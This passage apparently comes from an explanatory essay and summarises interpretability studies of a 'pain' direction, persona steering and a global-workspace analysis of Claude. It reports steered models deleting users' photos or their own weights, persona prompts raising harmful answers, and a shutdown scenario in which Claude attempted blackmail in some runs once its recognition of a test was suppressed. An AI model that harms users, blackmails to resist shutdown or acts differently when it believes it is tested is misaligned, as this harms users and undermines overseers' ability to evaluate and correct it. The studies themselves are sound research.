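Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, report the clearest evidence of a difference between self and other. They extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, harmless sensations and other things people might confuse with pain. They then measured it in 420 short conversations, including some in which the user insulted, rejected or threatened the model and others in which the user was suffering. The table gives the average strength of each direction, in standard deviations from the average conversation.

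| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |

In all 25 models, the pain direction was stronger for harm to the model than for a suffering user. Fear and negative emotion responded somewhat more to the user's suffering. Wording explains only part of the pain result. When the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", so that users insulted themselves, the pain direction rose only about half as far above its level in neutral conversations.

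But Tagliabue and colleagues took their measurements just as the model was about to reply, so they acknowledge that the direction may represent the pain of whoever speaks next, not the model's own. A novelist must also track which character has just been insulted to write that character's answer.

The researchers also tested how the pain direction affects behaviour. They trained three Qwen models to stop denying that they could feel pain, then offered them buttons with harmful effects, such as deleting the user's photos or the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the network). Under pain steering, the models pressed such buttons in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without it. They did this even when they were promised nothing in return.

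An animal in pain will accept a loss to get relief, but these models chose harm though no relief was offered. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. The direction strongly affects behaviour, but not in the way we would most expect if it worked like pain.

### Characters that a model can play

Representing a trait isn't enough to produce it. A chatbot trained on thousands of crime novels usually doesn't behave like a criminal, and Lu and colleagues studied why. They had three open models answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to demon, and recorded the average activations for each role. These activations varied mainly along a scale from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to analysts and reviewers. The models' default Assistant was close to the analyst end.

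A model can also describe itself accurately while playing a part. When Lu and colleagues told a Qwen model that it was a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The model was already able to produce this character before the steering, but did not normally do so.

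However, a character's traits do affect a model's conduct while the model is playing that character. The three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of dangerous questions when they received the question alone, and to 65.3–88.5% when the prompt also told them to play someone likely to help, such as a violent extremist. The choice of character matters as well as the character's distance from the Assistant. Demons and angels are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel.

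Models can also leave the Assistant role without being told to. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it while helping with code, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. Lu and colleagues reduced the resulting harm by setting a minimum, τ, for the strength of the Assistant direction. If τ is 5 and the strength falls to 3, the method adds 2. If the strength is 6, it changes nothing. With the best settings, the method cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable on standard tests.

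Much of the Assistant seems to come from human characters that models learn before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training appears to select and adapt such a character, but Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" the model to that character.

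So a chatbot can represent a criminal without acting like one, but this may be because it is acting as another character made largely from human traits. In this respect, it is more like the AI that imitated homeowners than the one that used a model of humans to pursue a separate goal.

### A workspace without separate modules

Gurnee and colleagues found a different kind of division inside Anthropic's Claude models. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors working separately and a small shared space that passes selected information between them. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later.

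About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the model's middle layers. They account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations but strongly affect what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" became active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model reported thinking of rugby.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore have evidence for something like the shared space, but not for the specialised processors around it. They explicitly do not claim to have found encapsulated processors, and they see no clearly separable input systems of the kind Fodor described. An engineer could use their method to suppress the concept of fear in the shared space, but the method doesn't identify a fear module that she could study or remove on its own. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on whether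 models have experiences, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

The method does show how post-training gives the viewpoint of one character, Claude, a special place. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" became active in the post-trained model while it was still reading the message. At the same point in the base model, the active words were "pain", "now" and "feels". When the post-trained model played someone other than Claude, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often became active as its turn began, although it didn't say them.

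A model's internal objections do not always affect what it does. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes that people reasonably disagree about, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became strongly active inside the model, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival" became active before it replied, but it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. In most runs, it said that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "scenario" in the shared space, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other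 runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The model represented the motive and opportunity for blackmail in both conditions, but whether it acted on them depended partly on whether it also represented the situation as fictional.
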